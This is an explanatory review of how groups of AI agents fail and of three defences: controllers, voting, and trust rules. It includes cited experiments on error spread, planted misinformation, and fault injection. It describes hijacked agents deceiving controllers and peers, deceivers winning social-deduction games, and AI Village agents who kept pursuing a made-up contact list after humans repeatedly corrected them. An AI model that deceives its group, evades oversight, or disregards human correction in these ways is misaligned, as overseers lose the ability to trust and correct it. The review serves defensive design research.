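# Controllers, voting and trust as defences in groups of AI agents

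## Groups of AI agents, how they fail, and the three proposed defences

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the result. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs feed into one another. The agents can work on different parts of a large task at once and check one another's work. But mistakes and lies pass between them as easily as useful work does, and the whole group can adopt a single agent's wrong output. Researchers and engineers have proposed three kinds of defence: a controller that oversees the group, a requirement that several agents agree before a result is accepted, and rules for how far one agent believes or obeys another.

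### Agents and the links between them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that runs the loop and turns the model's text into actions. It can also pause the loop until a human approves the next step. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to other services. A program that sends a document to a language model once and files the answer does not count as an agent because it has no loop.

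A link is any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both agents can open. A shared file lets one agent influence another without addressing it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds that agents in a group may hold private information, may act for different people or organisations, and often write to each other in free text. Free text lets agents handle tasks nobody foresaw. It also makes their messages hard to check, because a program can easily confirm that a date field holds a date but has no comparable test for a paragraph.

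Suppose an insurer uses a group of agents to settle household claims. An intake agent reads what the customer sends and creates a record with a claim number, a policy number, the date of the incident, the amount and the supporting documents. Three assessors each decide whether the policy covers the loss and how much the insurer owes. A payment agent can move money. A controller assigns the claims and checks the results. The insurer wrote one specification for the assessors and runs three copies of it, each with its own working memory.

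This insurer is imaginary, but Allianz already has agents, called Nemo, that assess, verify and resolve simple claims. Groups that coordinate by design were still rare when Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026. The main exception was coding tools that start worker agents for sub-tasks. Many other products just passed a query from one agent to the next, often with only one agent active at a time. Public records of real failures are also scarce, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

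### The shape of the group

A group's topology is the pattern of which agents receive messages from which others. Experimenters use two overlapping sets of names for topologies. Some compare chain, flat and hierarchical groups, while others compare independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid ones.

| Topology | Who receives whose messages | The claims group in this shape |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent receives only its predecessor's output | Intake, then one assessor, then payment |
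| Flat, or decentralised | Members exchange messages as equals | The assessors discuss each claim and settle it among themselves |
| Hierarchical | One agent directs the others, who may or may not confer | The controller hands out claims and collects the assessments |
| Centralised | A hierarchy in which every message passes through the controller | The assessors report to the controller and never to each other |
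| Hybrid | A hierarchy with some direct links between workers | The assessors report to the controller and also compare notes |
| Independent | Members exchange nothing; a fixed rule merges their results | The assessors work alone and the majority figure stands |

The group's shape determines how far an error can travel before anyone can notice it. In a chain, a mistake at intake reaches every later agent, and none of them may have seen the customer's letter. In a flat group, one persuasive assessor can reach all the others directly. A hierarchy gives one member, the controller, a view of the whole task. In one experiment with faulty members, the hierarchy lost the least performance, but a mistake by the controller can affect everyone below.

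### Three ways for the group to go wrong

Suppose a customer writes in to claim $1,400 for a ruined carpet, and the intake agent records $14,000. The assessors see only the record, not the customer's letter. The policy covers carpets, so they approve the claim, and the payment agent pays it. A faulty agent is one that returns wrong output, whether by accident or by design. Here, only the intake agent is faulty. A cascade is the spread of an error like this one through agents that accept each other's output as input. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a group with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

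According to Reid and colleagues, three conditions make cascades likely: agents hand over work in free text, they share a base model and therefore its blind spots, and no one compares the final result with the original task. For the free-text problem, the researchers favour a fixed form for every handover, so that an empty field stops the process before the next agent guesses what is missing. This is sensible, but it would not have helped the insurer here. The wrong amount was in a properly completed field, and only a comparison with the letter would have exposed it.

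A group can also fail because someone plants a falsehood. For example, a customer whose policy excludes flood damage submits a forged letter in which the insurer appears to waive the exclusion. One assessor agent cites the letter in its notes, a second reads the notes as confirmation, and the last joins the majority. The group has reached a false consensus, a stable agreement on something untrue. Reid and colleagues trace false consensus to two causes. Agents with the same base model tend to make the same mistakes (correlated errors), and developers train language models to be agreeable to users, which also makes them more likely to agree with other agents.

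A false claim can spread among agents with little support, as happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested the list, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof. Four agents searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them that the list did not exist. Nobody had planted the falsehood, so this was an honest error that became a shared belief. It shows that mixing models from different companies does not guarantee that a group will avoid such errors.

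In the last failure, one member works against the rest. For example, an attacker takes over one assessor, which then approves inflated invoices from a single repair firm but handles every other claim correctly. It may give the controller one account and the other assessors another. Computer scientists call a faulty agent Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including strategically against the group. The term comes from work by Lamport and colleagues in 1982 on generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Current agents are not good at spotting traitors. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a benchmark in which agents play the party game Werewolf. The deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

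These differences matter when choosing a defence. An agent that makes an honest error does not adapt its behaviour to get past the group's checks. A forged letter comes from outside and leaves the members honest, so they can in principle still correct one another. A Byzantine assessor may know exactly how the group checks its work and plan around those checks.

### Three proposed defences

A controller, or orchestrator, is an agent or program that assigns work to other agents, checks what they return, or both. It suits the carpet claim best because it can compare the customer's letter with the final payment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' plain summary of the Gradient Institute's study of the same title, lists agents that keep a group on task among the remedies for errors that spread. The defence assumes that the controller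 sees enough of the original material, that no attacker has taken control of it, and that it does not make the same mistakes as the workers. The last assumption is doubtful when the controller is itself a language model. Reid and colleagues warn that such a judge can share the errors of the agents it evaluates or defer to them. A controller that consists of fixed rules avoids this problem but catches only the errors its rules cover.

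Agreement means that the payment agent acts only when, say, two of the three assessors return the same figure. This protects against one faulty assessor, whether honest or hostile, as long as the others are right and reach their answers independently. It would not catch the carpet claim, because all three assessors read the same wrong record and would approve it. Reid and colleagues treat a discuss-and-vote step mainly as a place where false consensus arises, and advise designers to mix models and hide the other agents' answers while each agent gives its initial response. Computer science has an older family of protocols for dealing with hostile members, called Byzantine fault tolerance. Schroeder de Witt considers it still unknown how much these protocols would reduce performance when agents interact freely in natural language. Groups of agents also often fail to agree at all.

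Rules of trust govern how much an agent believes other agents' messages and which requests it obeys. The insurer might weight each assessor's messages by a trust score, computed from its reputation, which is a shared record of past conduct. The payment agent pays only on a request with valid authorisation, however urgently an assessor asks. Rules of trust are meant to protect against forged letters as well as hostile members, because a document from a customer should have no power to change a policy. Trust scores assume that agents keep a stable identity and that past conduct predicts future conduct. The second assumption fails if an assessor behaves well on a hundred small claims and then cheats on a large one. Rules about authority do not depend on past conduct, but someone has to decide in advance who may order what.

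Several groups of researchers have called for such work, mostly in general terms. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), stressed the need for secure interaction protocols and for methods to detect correlated and compounding failures. Schroeder de Witt proposed a research field, multi-agent security, to study defences and secure protocols together with their drawbacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate and share context, deployers should test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, and safety controls should cover the whole system. A controller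 or a trust rule would fit this principle, but it does not specify which design to use, and Casper and Mindermann describe practice for multi-agent systems as a matter of ongoing research.

### Who is in a position to apply them

The defences an insurer can use depend on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents, and each tier inherits the risks of the one before. Their controls are not hard to sort into controllers, votes and rules of trust, though Reid and colleagues do not sort them this way.

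Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The insurer writes each specification, sets each permission and can read every log, so it can use all three defences. It can put a controller over the whole group, give the assessors different base models before they vote, and compute trust scores from complete records. An organisation can easily believe it is in this tier when it is not. If a customer's personal agent writes the claim, or a repair firm's agent answers the assessors' questions, the system now includes an agent that the insurer does not govern.

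Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. For example, repair firms' agents might submit quotes to several insurers on a shared platform. Each insurer's controller still directs that insurer's agents but cannot inspect or stop anyone else's. The platform takes over part of the controller's work and can enforce message formats, monitor all participants for suspicious patterns and suspend trading. A vote across organisations would need rules on who may vote and a shared identity register, or one firm could vote several times. Reputation becomes more useful here because the participants do not know one another, but it also depends on lasting identities, since an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. An insurer cannot reverse a payment on its own once another organisation has received it, so Reid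 and colleagues suggest waiting periods before transactions clear.

Nobody governs an open environment as a whole, so no controller can oversee every agent in it. Votes and reputations are also less reliable there, because one party can pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents for each. An insurer can learn very little from a count of endorsements on such a network. Reid and colleagues knew of no deployed reputation system that handles both fake identities and language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism when summarising other agents' reports.

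Even there, the insurer can still run a controller over its own agents, give them narrow permissions, hold votes among its own assessors, and treat every message from outside as untrusted. The alternative is for agents to adopt voluntary standards and deal only with others that can prove they follow the same ones. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance and consider most of the infrastructure for it immature.

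### How to judge a defence

Experiments on these defences report different quantities, and a design that does well on one may do badly on another. Six measures matter most.

- Fall in task performance: the share of tasks that the group completes correctly without a faulty member, less the share it completes with one. A group that drops from 90 correct claims in 100 to 81 has lost 9 percentage points, or 10% of its earlier performance. The two figures are easy to confuse.
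- Rate of successful manipulation: the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the outcome it wanted. An assessor that passes one inflated invoice in every thousand claims barely moves average performance, yet all its attempts may succeed.
- Liveness: the group reaches a decision at all.
- Validity: the decision satisfies a stated condition, for instance that an honest agent proposed it. If the honest assessors propose $1,300 and $1,400 and the group settles on $9,000, it has agreed but the decision is not valid in this sense. (Reid and colleagues use the same word for how well a test predicts behaviour in deployment.)
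- False alarms: honest agents or sound messages that the defence blocks or flags.
- Cost: model calls, waiting time and human attention. Three assessors on every claim need about three times the model calls of one, before any discussion between them.

The manipulation rate means little without liveness and false alarms, because a controller that rejects every claim has a manipulation rate of zero but is useless. A defence that looks accurate can still raise more false alarms than correct ones, because honest claims far outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and a defence catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. Staff then open about 59 files to find 9 frauds. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face a stream of requests begin to approve them by reflex, and they advise organisations to add known errors to the queue and count how many the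 staff catch.

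## Estimating whether an error will spread

A designer can start by drawing the group as a graph, with a dot for each agent and an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its output. Shared files need arrows too. If the insurer lets its three assessors discuss claims, the graph has arrows from the intake agent to each assessor, both ways between the assessors, and from each assessor to the payment agent. With this graph and two measured rates, the designer can roughly estimate whether one false statement will die out or spread through the group.

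### A model of one false claim

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) borrowed their method from the study of epidemics. Their model follows a single false claim, such as the forged letter's claim that the insurer has waived its flood exclusion. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it as true or reaches a conclusion that depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. The model gives each agent i a probability sᵢ(t) of having adopted the claim at round t. Coverage is the average of these probabilities over the group.

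Whether a false claim spreads depends on two rates. The passing rate β is the chance that an agent which has adopted the claim gets a given reader to adopt it in one round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, whether because it checks a source, corrects itself or forgets.

Suppose an assessor reads two colleagues. The chance that colleague j passes on the claim is β times the probability that j holds it, or βsⱼ, so the chance that j fails to do so is 1 − βsⱼ. If the colleagues act independently, the chance that both fail is the product of the two separate chances. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

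fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − βsⱼ(t)),

where the product runs over every agent j that agent i reads. The update rule adds the agents that keep the claim to those that newly adopt it:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t).

Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 for a fully connected group, in which every agent reads every other. Suppose three assessors form such a group and one of them accepts the forged letter. The probability that each of the other two has adopted the claim is 0.37 after one round and 0.64 after two. Coverage rises from 33% to 57% and then to 75%.

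### The threshold for growth

The rule becomes simpler while the claim is rare. Hardly any agent then hears it from two colleagues at once, and almost every agent is still free to adopt it. The chance of adopting it is then roughly β times the sum of the colleagues' probabilities. For the whole group at once,

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA)s(t).

The vector s lists the probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and A is the matrix whose entry in row i, column j is 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 otherwise. Over repeated rounds, the probabilities are multiplied by about 1 − δ + βρ per round, where ρ is the spectral radius of A. The claim spreads if this factor exceeds 1, or equivalently if βρ > δ.

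The spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A, measures how quickly the number of routes through the graph multiplies with each step. In a fully connected group of four, each agent can pass a message to the three others, including the one it came from. A message starting at one agent therefore has 3 routes of one step, 9 of two steps and 27 of three, so the radius is 3. For n fully connected agents, it is n − 1. In a two-way star, a central agent, or hub, exchanges messages with n − 1 outer agents, which never write to each other. The number of routes multiplies by n − 1 on the way out and by 1 on the way back. It therefore grows by a factor of n − 1 every two steps, which makes the radius √(n − 1).

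*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) credits the epidemic version of this threshold to Wang and colleagues in 2003. It also gives an upper bound on the radius that is useful for quick checks, namely the number of links the best-connected member has. Jamshidi (2026) includes the strength of each link in the matrix in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, so the boundary there is a radius of 1.

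With β at 0.37, βρ is 1.11 in a fully connected group of four. A recovery rate cannot exceed 1, so self-correction cannot prevent early growth in fully connected groups of four or more. In a two-way star with the same β, βρ does not exceed 1 until there are nine agents. The insurer could therefore make false claims less likely to spread by changing which agents read each other's messages. If the controller and the three assessors all exchange messages, the radius is 3. If the assessors exchange messages only with the controller, the radius falls to 1.73 and βρ to 0.64, so a false claim dies out if agents drop it at a rate above 0.64 per round. The one-way arrows from intake and to payment do not affect the radius, because no message can come back along them.

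### Measured spread

To estimate the two rates, Xie and colleagues gave one agent in a group of five a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each topology. The radius and βρ below follow from the links they describe.

| Group of five agents | Radius ρ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
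| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 0.98 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Chain with some return links | 0 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.47 | 0.82 |

For the star and the fully connected group, βρ is far above δ and the codeword reached almost every agent, as the threshold predicts. The recovery rates are tiny, perhaps because a meaningless codeword gives an agent nothing to check or doubt. These rates measure how agents copy a message more than how they are persuaded by it.

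The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Xie and colleagues fitted two rates to four data points per topology. They also started the calculation with the same adoption probability for every agent, which discards where the codeword entered. In a group of five, a single adopter is already 20% of the members, so the claim is hardly ever as rare as the derivation requires. β is supposed to describe the agents, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 depending on how they are linked. A designer who measures β in a chain therefore cannot safely use it to predict what a fully connected group will do.

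Xie and colleagues then tried six open-source frameworks for building groups of agents, with three or four agents in each group. They placed a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's standing instructions. Every agent adopted it in MetaGPT (a chain), LangGraph and CrewAI (both stars), and AutoGen and CAMEL (both fully connected through a shared conversation). In LangChain, another chain, average coverage was 89%. The agents assigned to review the work in these groups did not reliably stop the spread. However, standing instructions carry more authority than an ordinary message, so this was a harsher test than a slip by one agent.

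The model fitted less well when Xie and colleagues applied it to logs of deliberate attacks. Its predictions of coverage were typically off by about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the codeword. Network shape alone did not determine whether attacks succeeded. CrewAI and LangGraph are both star-shaped, but attacks succeeded in 42% of runs on CrewAI and in nearly all runs on LangGraph.

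### Why the threshold fails for a one-way chain

An error can reach every agent in a one-way chain even though βρ is 0. The spectral radius ρ is 0 because every route ends at the last agent, so by this measure the error should never grow, however gullible the agents are. At the fitted β of 0.92, an error crosses all four links of a five-agent chain on the first pass with probability 0.92⁴, or about 0.72, and later rounds give it further chances.

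The chain in the table is of this kind. Xie and colleagues define it with links from each agent only to the next, and they report a final coverage of 0.92 for it. LangChain also passes work strictly forward in their set-up, so their results include two clear cases that the threshold misses.

The threshold indicates whether a claim can persist by circulating, which is not the main concern in a one-way chain. In such a chain, the claim eventually fades if there is any recovery at all, but the insurer loses its money the first time the payment agent acts on it. For these groups, the designer should multiply the passing rates along the path. Liu's *Contagion Networks* (2026), which models how preferences spread among agents that evaluate work, uses this kind of product with a separate factor for each pair of agents. That is more realistic than using one β for every link, but it requires many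 more measurements.

You can't tell which calculation applies from the word "chain" alone. In *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent in a chain exchanges messages with both its neighbours. Five agents linked this way have a radius of 1.73, and at a β of 0.92 no recovery rate would prevent early growth. Planted misinformation did significant harm in all three topologies the study tested, including the two-way chain.

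### Where the error starts

The threshold also does not account for which agent makes the first mistake. Xie and colleagues tested whether this matters in the two star frameworks by planting the error in either the hub or an outer agent.

| Framework | Infection rate, error starts at hub | Infection rate, error starts at outer agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

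An error in the hub reaches every other agent directly, while an outer agent's error must first get past the hub. The linear model correctly predicts that the hub has more influence, but it understates the difference. In a star of four agents, it gives the hub only about 1.7 times an outer agent's influence on early growth. With the fitted rates, the full model predicts that an outer agent's error will also take over eventually, but later than the hub's. In practice, the hub mostly blocked outer agents' errors. The insurer should therefore check the controller's output more carefully than any one assessor's.

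In a chain of agents, the first agent's errors are the main concern. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, put 673 multiple-choice questions through chains of a planner, an executor and a critic, using eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The planner proposed an answer, the executor saw it and gave its own, and the critic reviewed the result. Barrak considers the planner's error rate the strongest predictor of failure. It ranged from under 1% for Gemini on programming questions to 40% for GPT-4o on exam questions.

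Part of the planner's importance comes from Barrak's scoring rule, which counts a failure as the planner's when all three agents are wrong. A question too hard for any of them therefore counts as a planning failure. The "plan" was also just a first answer, so the result is weaker evidence about agents that divide a long task into steps.

The later agents corrected more than the small fraction of earlier errors that Reid and colleagues describe in their summary. Barrak reports repair rates between 1% and 10%, but these fit the accuracy figures only if they are percentages of all questions rather than of wrong answers. When GPT-4o was the planner on the exam questions, 213 of the first answers were wrong, but only 84 of the final answers were. Across all the chains, the final answers contained nearly a quarter fewer errors than the first ones.

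The later agents' success in correcting errors depended on which models they were. When Claude and Gemini followed GPT-4o, the final answer was wrong on 24 of the 263 exam questions, compared with 60 when two more copies of GPT-4o followed it. When Gemini, the strongest model, went first, the chains ended with about as many errors as they started with. A good first agent makes fewer mistakes, but the agents after it may be unable to catch them.

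The format of the handover also affected accuracy on the programming questions. Three copies of Claude working in sequence answered 61% of them correctly with plain handovers and 98% with a structured format. The same change made almost no difference on logic questions.

### What the independence assumption hides

The product in the formula for fᵢ is correct only if colleagues' attempts to pass on the claim are independent. Suppose the payment agent finds the supposed waiver in the notes of all three assessors. With β at 0.37, it has a 75% chance of adopting the claim if the attempts are independent. If the agent instead judges once whether a waiver is plausible, the chance stays at 37%. If it takes three matching notes as confirmation, the chance could be higher than 75%. If repetition adds little, that might explain why the fitted β was so low in the fully connected group, where each agent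 could hear the codeword from four others, but Xie and colleagues did not test this.

Averages also don't show how bad the worst runs are. Suppose four agents read a false claim and each adopts it with probability 0.37. If they decide independently, all four adopt it about 2% of the time. If they share a base model and always decide alike, an extreme case of correlated errors, all four adopt it 37% of the time. The expected number of adopters is 1.48 in both cases, so the threshold doesn't distinguish between them.

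The model tracks probabilities, but the outcome of any one run also depends on chance. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) simulated groups of 32 agents with a similar model, in which early growth begins when a measure called the invasion factor exceeds 1. The paper counted an outbreak when at least seven agents repeated the claim. In one set of runs, outbreaks occurred 5% of the time at a factor of 0.64, below the threshold, and 20% of the time at 1.20, above it.

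The model also holds β and δ constant, although Xie and colleagues argue that corrections become harder once agents have built further work on a false premise. Their evidence is thin. Moving the correction from step 2 to step 6 raised the number of rounds with polluted output before it from 1.0 to 3.9, but mostly because a later correction leaves more rounds in which output can be polluted. They describe the ratio βρ/δ as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

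### Cutting links

Removing links lowers the radius, but this helps only if the remaining links do not become stronger. Niu and colleagues show that when each sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers, the threshold does not depend on the number of links. An assessor that answers questions one at a time may be close to this case, but one that writes to a shared log is not, because every reader gets the whole message.

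To test the case in which every link carries a full message, Niu and colleagues linked six copies of xAI's grok-4.3 and gave one a false answer. With two, four and five neighbours, the starting agent convinced an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of them. The share was always one third because of the design. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability, two of the six sources were rated lower than the false report, and the model followed the ratings in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that more links expose more agents, but it does not measure how readily agents believe a false claim on their own.

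Links between agents also spread corrections. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, took 500 questions that a group of six GPT-3.5 agents answered correctly and forced one agent to give a wrong answer. They scored how often the group's answer changed, with less weight on well-connected agents. The score was highest when the agents had the most links and up to 19% lower in a chain. They then took 500 questions that the group got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. The most densely linked group did best, scoring 10.5% higher than the chain. None of these graphs contained a loop, so all had a spectral radius of 0 and the threshold could not have ranked them.

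Accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links. Shen and colleagues recommend giving accurate agents many links and error-prone agents few. The insurer could follow this advice only if it already knew which of its assessors were prone to error, but all three run from the same specification.

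## Putting a controller over the group

A controller can assign work, inspect the results, reject or merge them, and stop the process. Designers can grant these powers separately. The insurer's controller might assign claims and read the assessments but have no power to stop a payment. If it flagged the $14,000 carpet, the payment agent would still pay for it.

### Choices in building one

A controller can be a language model, a fixed program or a mix of both. A language model can read the customer's letter and judge whether an assessor's reasoning follows from it. It can also misread the letter, and anyone whose text reaches it can try to persuade it. A fixed program can check that the policy exists, that the payment stays under the policy's limit, and that the amount equals the sum of the receipts. Nobody can persuade it to skip a rule, but it will accept a forged waiver if every field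 is filled in.

Designers also choose between a single controller and several levels of review. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a system of more than 50 agents that their company, Isotopes AI, runs for its customers. Planners write a plan, executors carry it out, and separate critics review the plan, the code and the output. Any critic can veto a result, even if every other agent accepts it, and send the work back to the team that produced it. The system sets its acceptance criteria before the work starts, and the agent that wrote the code cannot declare it finished.

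Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that this design catches over 90% of errors before a user sees them, at an overhead of 38.6%, in an evaluation on 522 production sessions. These are a company's figures for its own product. The 90% is also hard to establish in production, because calculating it requires counting the errors that got through, which may have gone unnoticed.

The remaining choice is when to inspect. Checking the final result takes little work and can catch mistakes from every stage, but only after other agents have built on them. Checking every message catches errors earlier, but it adds at least one step per message, and each check could reject sound work.

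A controller can also miss a conflict because it receives too little information. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues give the example of two workers analysing a company, where one assumes that the financial year ends in December and the other assumes March. The parent agent receives two sets of figures that don't fit together and has no way to tell why. Their own system is designed to keep raw data away from the agents, which write code that runs elsewhere and get back only summaries. This saves space in each agent's working memory and should also keep some hostile text out of it. The same design would be a poor choice for the insurer if it meant that the controller never saw the customer's letter.

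### One faulty worker in three kinds of group

Much of the evidence for hierarchies comes from one early experiment. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran six existing systems of two to five agents on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made one agent in each system faulty by changing its instructions or altering its messages, without the other agents knowing. The systems wrote short programs, solved arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translated ambiguous sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. All scores run from 0 to 100.

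| Group | Systems | Average score, no fault | Average score, one faulty worker | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | MAD, AgentVerse | 60.4 | 54.9 | 5.5 |
| Flat | CAMEL, SPP | 60.9 | 50.4 | 10.5 |
| Chain | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 61.4 | 37.7 | 23.7 |

The paper's abstract gives these falls as percentages, but they are in points. In relative terms, the hierarchies lost about 9% of their performance and the chains 39%. The hierarchies also lost the least when Huang and colleagues repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

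These results are little evidence about a bad controller, because in all the main tests the fault was in a worker. They also don't show that the controller helped, because the systems compared differ both in whether they have a controller and in whether they produce a second answer. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides between them, so when one debater is faulty the judge still has a sound answer to choose. In MetaGPT, one agent writes the program and no other agent offers an alternative. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer.

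The results for single systems suggest that much of the protection came from the second answer. On programming with GPT-3.5 and altered messages, MAD lost 8.5 points, while AgentVerse, the other hierarchy, lost 23.2, the same as MetaGPT. SPP and Self-collaboration handled only programming, so flat groups and chains were each represented by just one system on the other three tasks.

A smaller test in the appendix comes closer to isolating the controller's effect. Huang and colleagues built two groups of four GPT-3.5 agents, one with a leader and three workers, the other with every agent exchanging answers with every other. Without faults, the group with a leader scored 36 on the arithmetic problems and the group without one scored 28. Under the two kinds of fault, the first group's score fell by 6 and 8 points, and the second's by 8 and 12. This favours the leader, but there were only 50 problems,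 so the differences between the groups' losses amount to one problem and two problems.

### Adding a reviewer to a weak group

Huang and colleagues then tried to repair the weaker groups without rebuilding them. They tested two additions. The Challenger is an instruction for every agent to question the work it receives, and the Inspector is an extra agent that reads and corrects every message in transit. The table gives the results for Self-collaboration, a chain of three agents that write and test programs.

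| Addition | No fault | Fault in the agent's instructions | Fault in its messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The abstract's claim that these additions recover up to 96.4% comes from this table. Faulty instructions lowered the chain's performance by 32.9 points, and the two additions together restored 31.7 of them. This is the best result for one system on one task, and it measures the share of lost performance recovered, not the share of errors that the agents caught. For altered messages, the figure is 93%.

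The Challenger, which needs no controller, recovered 83% and 88% of the loss on its own. The Inspector recovered 95% and 76%. A designer with an existing chain might therefore start with the Challenger instruction, which adds no agent, and add an Inspector if that isn't enough. Neither did much harm when there was no fault.

A faulty agent does more damage by making small mistakes often than by making large ones occasionally. Averaged over all six systems, programming scores fell to 60.6 when a fifth of the faulty agent's messages had errors in a fifth of their lines. The score fell to 47.5 when the share of bad messages rose to three fifths, but only to 53.8 when the share stayed at a fifth and three fifths of their lines were wrong. Other agents noticed the badly broken messages and sent them back. An inspector that reads only some of the messages would eventually identify an agent that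 often makes small mistakes, but would let most of its errors through.

### Groups without a planted fault

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied the mistakes that agents make unprompted. A 2026 revision reports 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget throughout. In the centralised groups, one controller directed three workers for up to five rounds. In the independent groups, three agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

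The study uses two measures of error amplification, and their results differ greatly. The task-level measure divides the share of tasks that a group fails by the share that a single agent fails, so a value of 1.18 means the group fails 18% more tasks. The trace-level measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents generate as they work. Kim and colleagues put the task-level values at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall success rates imply slightly lower values, which the table shows.

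| Architecture | Tasks completed | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Centralised groups failed 53.7% of tasks and independent groups 63.0%, a reduction of about 15%. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 therefore don't mean that a controller removes three quarters of a group's errors. Nor can the 17.2 mean that independent agents get 17 times as many answers wrong as single agents. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, so even a group that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures.

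Kim and colleagues encourage the misreading by attributing the 17.2 to individual mistakes that cascade to the final output. Independent agents never read each other's work, so mistakes can't cascade between them. The paper also records no coordination failures for independent groups, which is hard to reconcile with the 17.2 being a measure of the extra work such failures cause. The trace-level figure did not help predict performance once the analysis included the other properties of coordination (p = 0.658). For these reasons, the figure deserves little weight in design decisions.

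The comparison with independent agents also favours the controller, because those groups had no way to choose between good and bad outputs. Centralised groups did about as well as a single agent on average, but the results differed greatly on particular tasks. On financial analysis, centralised groups completed 63.1% of tasks compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, centralised groups did 50.3% worse than a single agent and independent agents did 70.0% worse. On the other four benchmarks, the changes for centralised groups relative to a single agent were +0.2% for web research, −1.2% for office work, −3.1% for repairing software and −19.2% for work at a computer's command line.

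Judging by the logs of the two extreme cases, the difference seems to come from how well each task divides. A financial question divides naturally, so one worker can read regulatory news, another can read company filings and a third can study the effects on operations, and the controller combines their findings. To craft an object in the game, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts. The controller split this into looking up the recipe, checking an inventory that everyone could already see, and crafting. Only the crafting needed a worker, and the messages about the other two steps used up the budget.

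The study's best-supported result is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. A single agent probably completes well over 45% of routine household claims, so the insurer should not expect a controller to make its agents more accurate on them. The insurer would use a controller to limit the damage when something goes wrong, but this would take more computation. Centralised groups averaged 27.7 turns of reasoning per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

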